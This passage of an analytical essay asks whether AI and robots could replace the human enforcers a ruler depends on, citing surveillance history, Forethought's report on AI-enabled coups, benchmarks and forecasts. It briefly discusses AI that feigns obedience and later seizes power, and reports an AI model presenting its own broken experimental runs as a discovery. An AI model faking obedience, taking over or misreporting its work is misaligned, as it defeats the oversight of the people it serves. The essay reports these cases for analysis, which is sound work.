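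Freezing bank accounts takes even less labour. During the truckers' protests of February 2022, Canada's government used emergency powers to have banks freeze more than 200 accounts. This put pressure on people without physical force, but police still had to clear the trucks out of central Ottawa. A ruler who freezes accounts often gives everyone a reason to keep savings in cash or abroad, which hurts the banks and makes the next freeze less effective. People whose accounts are frozen can also get food from family and keep organising.

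Killing suspects avoids the need to arrest and imprison them. During President Rodrigo Duterte's campaign against drugs in the Philippines, police killed more than 6,000 people between 2016 and 2022 by the government's own count. But they also arrested more than 300,000, so the killing did not replace arrests, and the jails were badly overcrowded. The police also lost whatever the dead suspects knew and gave living ones less reason to surrender. In March 2025, after Duterte had left office, Philippine police arrested him and sent him to the International Criminal Court in The Hague, where he faced charges of crimes against humanity. A ruler who expects to be prosecuted after leaving office has a strong reason never to give up power.

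All three methods still require the government to know whom to punish, and some mistakes are harder to correct than others. A bank can unfreeze an account in minutes, but nobody can bring back a man the police killed because he shared a suspect's name.

### Repair, supply and supervision

Automation creates jobs as well as removing them. Jones and Tonetti give "repair the computer" as an example of a task that did not always exist. Suppose the invented government replaces most of its officers and guards with 50,000 robots, each of which needs 40 hours of repairs a year. The repairs would take 2 million hours a year, or 1,250 technicians working 1,600 hours each. If one person can supervise 100 robots, 500 supervisors have to be on duty at all times, which takes about 2,700 employees. These jobs would raise the number of people the government needs from 6,500 to about 10,450.

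A strike by the technicians would work slowly. If 2 per cent of the working robots broke down each week and nobody repaired them, 82 per cent would still be working after ten weeks and half after about eight months. In that time the ruler could train new technicians and use parts from broken robots to repair others. The technicians would have much more power during an uprising in which crowds were smashing robots every day. They could also do more harm by staying at work and repairing the robots badly.

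Suppliers have a similar problem. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced computer chips, so its staff or the Dutch government could make it hard for a ruler to get new chips, but they could not switch off chips the ruler already had. A worker who makes motors for warehouse robots may never learn that a police force bought some of them.

Power station workers could stop the robots much sooner, because robots need charging and data centres need constant power. But they would also cut off electricity to hospitals and their own homes. A ruler who expected a strike could install separate generators for the data centres and robot depots, though these would need fuel, and people or machines to deliver it.

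Supervisors' power depends most on what the robots do when no supervisor responds. A walkout stops all arrests at once if each one needs a supervisor's approval. But if the robots go ahead unless a supervisor objects, arrests continue and the walkout removes the only people who might have objected. A ruler could switch from the first arrangement to the second with a software update, perhaps on the first morning of a strike. Without supervisors, though, the robots' mistakes would go uncorrected, and mistaken arrests of the ruler's own supporters could hurt the ruler within weeks.

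The engineers who can change the robots' software may have more power than anyone else in the system. One of them might be able to disable all 50,000 robots in a night, which no prison guard could do. But an engineer who can make the robots stop may also be able to make them obey someone else. A careful ruler would therefore require several engineers to approve every change, which would also keep any single engineer from stopping the robots.

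## Does the past show that some task will stay human?

The last enforcers have power over a ruler only while machines cannot do their work. People who think some task will always stay human often point to the past. Their argument has three steps:

1. Every earlier technology left some tasks to people.
2. AI is a technology of the same kind.
3. So AI will leave some tasks to people too.

This is the one-more-step view. Its rival, the full-coverage view, is that advanced AI and robots could do every task.

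### Did every earlier technology leave work to people?

Machine guns, bombers, wiretaps, sensors and drones all left some tasks that only people could do. But machines also took over other tasks completely, so fewer such tasks remained.

Even if every past machine left some tasks to people, a later one may not. In the nineteenth century, railways created work for horses, which had to haul goods to and from the stations. That record was a poor guide to the effect of petrol engines, which were small enough to fit in lorries and tractors and took over the hauling and ploughing. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s and about 3 million by 1960. People can learn new work far more easily than horses can, so they will not necessarily be replaced in the same way.

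The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating how likely a run like this is to continue. If something has happened on all *n* occasions so far, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it will happen next time is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). After five technologies, the chance that the sixth also leaves work to people is 6/7, or 86 per cent. By the same reasoning, the chance that all of the next ten do is 6/16, or 38 per cent.

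These figures are only rough, because there are only five cases and a drone is partly a combination of earlier machines. But they show why the same record can be fairly good evidence about the next technology and poor evidence about all later ones. The rule also assumes that we know nothing else, but we know a good deal about AI.

### The case that AI is different

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the full-coverage argument in *AI-enabled coups* (Forethought, April 2025). They consider AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategic planning and public administration, and controls robots that can replace soldiers and manual workers.

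AI that could do anything a new recruit could do would replace the whole worker, whereas a wiretap replaced only one of the worker's tasks. When wiretaps recorded more calls than the Stasi could interpret, it needed more listeners, and only people could do that job. Such AI would take over the listening, as well as the job of repairing the recorders.

The report also estimates how many AI workers there could be. It assumes that by 2030 the largest AI company will be able to do about 10²³ calculations a second, and that a human brain does between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies. Each could work all 8,760 hours of the year, while an American employee works about 1,800. Even a million analysts would be more than any secret police force has had. Robots can't be copied like software, because someone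 has to build each one.

In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview with the podcast AXRP, Davidson says that soldiers in Ghana once seized power, but discontent spread so widely through society that they handed it back. He thinks rulers with sufficiently powerful AI might instead replace people who stopped cooperating.

The argument depends on some large assumptions. Forethought states that the AI would need capabilities "far beyond those we see today" (early 2025), and that robotics would need to advance a lot for robots to match people at every task. Governments and armies would also have to use these systems.

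The machines would have to obey as well. The report says its analysis holds whether or not developers learn to make AI do what they intend, because a coup might succeed with AI that only pretended to obey and later seized power for itself. That is reasonable for a coup, which can be over in a day. Davidson thinks a tenth of the armed forces could be enough to carry one out if the rest did nothing. But a ruler who wants to run prisons without human guards for twenty years needs machines that keep obeying that whole time.

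In one of the report's scenarios, an army in a hurry trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without clearly saying which comes first. The robots then carry out some illegal orders, but a ruler could not be sure they would carry out all of them.

The argument is also somewhat circular, because AI that can do everything a person can do leaves no task to people by definition. The argument shows what such AI would mean for a ruler, but not that anyone will build it.

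### What the leftover tasks had in common

A stronger reason to doubt the historical argument is that the tasks left to humans all needed language, perception, judgement or dexterity. Interpreting a telephone call takes language, recognising a suspect takes perception, deciding whether to arrest him takes judgement, and handcuffing him takes dexterity. Hiram Maxim was not trying to build any of these abilities into his gun, so its lack of them is weak evidence of how hard they are to automate. AI and robotics researchers are working directly on all four.

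Past attempts to automate these abilities are a better guide than guns and bombers. In January 1954, researchers at Georgetown University and IBM showed a computer translating some sixty Russian sentences into English, and predicted that practical machine translation was a few years away. In 1966, a committee advising the American government saw little prospect of it, and most of the funding stopped. Someone who concluded in 1966 that good translation needed a human would have been right for about fifty years but would be wrong today.

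In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi see AI as another stage in an industrial revolution that began two centuries ago, rather than as a new kind of technology. They compare language models to libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which all reorganise relations between people. In their view, someone who uses a language model is dealing indirectly with the many people whose writing it was trained on. They do not expect AI to produce a "truly post-human bureaucracy".

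A ruler who wants to be rid of human enforcers is worried that they will refuse orders, for instance by leaving a name off an arrest list or warning a suspect. The people who wrote a model's training data can do neither, even if the model's knowledge comes from them.

### How fast is AI taking over the leftovers?

If AI improved only in narrow areas, some kinds of work might stay out of its reach for a long time. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI improves this way by having experienced workers evaluate its output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from many occupations. They found broad, continuous improvement and little sign of sudden jumps in particular areas. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70 per cent in the third quarter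 of 2025. If the trend continues, AI will succeed at most text tasks 88 to 97 per cent of the time by 2030, although success here means only minimally sufficient work.

Progress on whole projects has been even faster. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents produce work at least as good as a professional's on real freelance projects. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent.

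AI companies are also automating their own work. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Claude writes more than 90 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its software. In OpenAI's research organisation, AI agents contribute 5.7 workdays of effort for each workday of human labour. The paper concludes that the leading companies are close to fully handing over the execution of AI research and development to AI.

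But much of this work is easy to check, because code either passes its tests or fails them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research and write papers about it, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. This matters for coercion, where people often cannot check the answer. For example, the police may never learn whether the caller who mentioned a wedding was planning a strike.

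The research organisation Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tested AI on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October met 65 per cent of Epoch's requirements for its employees. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, ran an experiment on other AI models but set the length limit for their answers too low, so 22 per cent of the runs produced nothing. It then presented the empty runs as an important discovery about the models. An intelligence analyst who made the same kind of mistake might think a suspect had gone suspiciously silent when the microphone was broken.

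Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested newer models in November. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent, but none of the six models met Epoch's standard on any task. This is good evidence that AI could not yet replace Epoch's staff. It is weaker evidence that the gap will last, partly because Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task from the test after AI became good enough at it. If a test drops tasks once AI has mastered them, AI will keep failing the tasks that remain, just as a list of leftover tasks will always contain only those that machines have not taken over.

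### Physical work

All these tests involve work on a computer. Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, but his definition covers only intellectual tasks on a computer. It explicitly excludes dealing with the physical world and with other people, which is most of a prison guard's job.

Robots are much further behind. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* (2026) found in February that companies were already using autonomous robots to deliver food, move goods around warehouses and inspect remote infrastructure, but not for most industrial and household tasks. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports a Stanford finding that robots still fail roughly 88 per cent of household tasks. Those tasks don't involve a person who resists, as a suspect might.

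Robots can still improve unexpectedly fast. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* interviews the test's creator, who chose tasks he thought would need a sense of touch, such as inserting a key and spreading peanut butter. Robots without one passed within months, and he says he "wildly underestimated" what they could do with cameras and simple grippers. They learned each task from hundreds of demonstrations in which a person steered the robot. Police could collect similar demonstrations of arrests, but someone who fights back does something different each time.

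Language models may help by supervising the software that moves a robot. Anthropic found that supervision by earlier models made a robot arm much worse at its tasks, while the best current models do far less harm. The strongest models improved the results on tasks that the arm's software could not do alone.

### Do institutions set the pace?

AI may be able to do a task long before anyone lets it. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects on society will come more slowly because they depend on how fast people and organisations change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years.

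Two of the three had made a similar case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which argues that adoption lags decades behind invention where mistakes are dangerous. They call even electricity and the internet "normal", so they don't mean that AI will matter little. The roboticist Rodney Brooks likewise writes that the technologies that reshaped the world economy, from sailing ships to shipping containers, each took more than 50 years of continuous large-scale use to do so.

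A ruler may not have to wait that long. Much of the delay in medicine exists to protect patients, and a government that does not care about wrongful arrests can skip the equivalent precautions. It also needs to automate only its police and prisons, a small part of the economy. Armies at war also adopt machines quickly, as Ukraine did with ground robots.

Other delays affect dictators as much as anyone. Their prisons are old, their local governments run out of money, and their officials may be slow to install a system that will eliminate their jobs. Kapoor and colleagues treat such bottlenecks as a starting point for finding out what could be changed. Their argument is good evidence that automation will take longer than the technology alone would suggest, but it does not show that any task will always need a person.

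### "Never", "not yet" and "not allowed"

When people say that a task will stay human, they may mean that machines can never do it, that machines cannot do it yet, or that someone will stop machines from doing it. The history of coercion supports some of these claims much more strongly than others.

The past strongly supports the claim that machines have not yet taken over every task of coercion. No aircraft in the 1920s could arrest a sheikh, and no police force seems to have reported a robot handcuffing anyone by December 2026. These are facts about the machines of the time, so they don't show that any task will stay human.

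The past gives almost no support to the claim that machines will never be able to do some task of coercion. That claim would need a reason why no possible machine could do the task, and the fact that a bomber could not do it isn't enough. Where the law lets only people make arrests, machines are not allowed to make them, but a legislature could change that.

History gives some support to "not allowed". In Palestine the army rejected Arthur Harris's proposal to bomb villages, and Britain banned the bombing of villages during Sheikh Mahmud's last campaign, although its aircraft could easily have bombed them. But British commanders bombed villages at other times, so the restraint depended on who was in charge and what they hoped to gain.

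Forethought relies on such limits to prevent AI-enabled coups. It recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and never let one person direct enough of it to seize power. It also accepts that a powerful leader might remove many of these safeguards. A ruler who wants to replace the enforcers could also be the person who decides what the machines may do.

### When do forecasters expect full automation?

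If a task is human only because machines cannot do it yet, the important question is how long that will last. The earliest dates come from forecasts about research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* when a "superhuman AI researcher" will exist. That is roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers far more jobs. The institute asked AI experts, and forecasters with excellent records, when AI would outperform leading professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts thought there was an 80 per cent chance of this before 2100. They would probably put the chance at 50 per cent by the late 2050s, which is later than the date they gave, because that date assumes it will happen before 2100.

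Forecasts that include physical work are older or narrower. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) discusses a large 2023 survey of AI researchers about when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The Metaculus question *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* covers a single job that needs nimble fingers, and only 19 people had answered it.

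| Forecaster | Made in | What it covers | Median or most likely date | Physical work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | No |
| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | All mainly non-physical occupations | 2050, if before 2100 | No |
| Superforecasters in the same survey | April–May 2026 | All mainly non-physical occupations | 2047, if before 2100 | No |
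| Metaculus | 2026 | Building a personal computer | August 2030 | Yes, one task |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Every task | 2047 | Yes |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Every occupation | 2116 | Yes |

The last two rows are hard to reconcile. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, yet the researchers put the two 69 years apart. Their answers evidently depended heavily on the wording of the question. The answers also changed quickly, with dates 13 years earlier for every task and 48 years earlier for every occupation than in a survey taken the year before. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the two questions and suggests quoting a range, from a 20 per cent chance that full automation is feasible by 2048 to an 80 per cent chance by 2103.

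Economists expect most workers to keep working even if AI advances fast. In the "rapid" scenario of Karger and colleagues' *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks. The median forecast for that scenario is that 55 per cent of American adults will be working or looking for work in 2050, down from 62.6 per cent in 2025, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*. But people may keep jobs that machines could do, so the forecast does not imply that any task will need them.

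Recent forecasts of AI's abilities have mostly been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with predictions by experts, superforecasters, company leaders and himself. Only the company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026. Most other forecasts were lower, but AI reached 94 per cent by September 2026. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054, but it seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important problems.

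Forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. The predictions that turned out too slow were mainly about mathematics, programming and company revenue, so they are a poor reason to make the dates for robots earlier by the same amount. None of the forecasts in the table covers when a robot will be able to restrain an adult who fights back.
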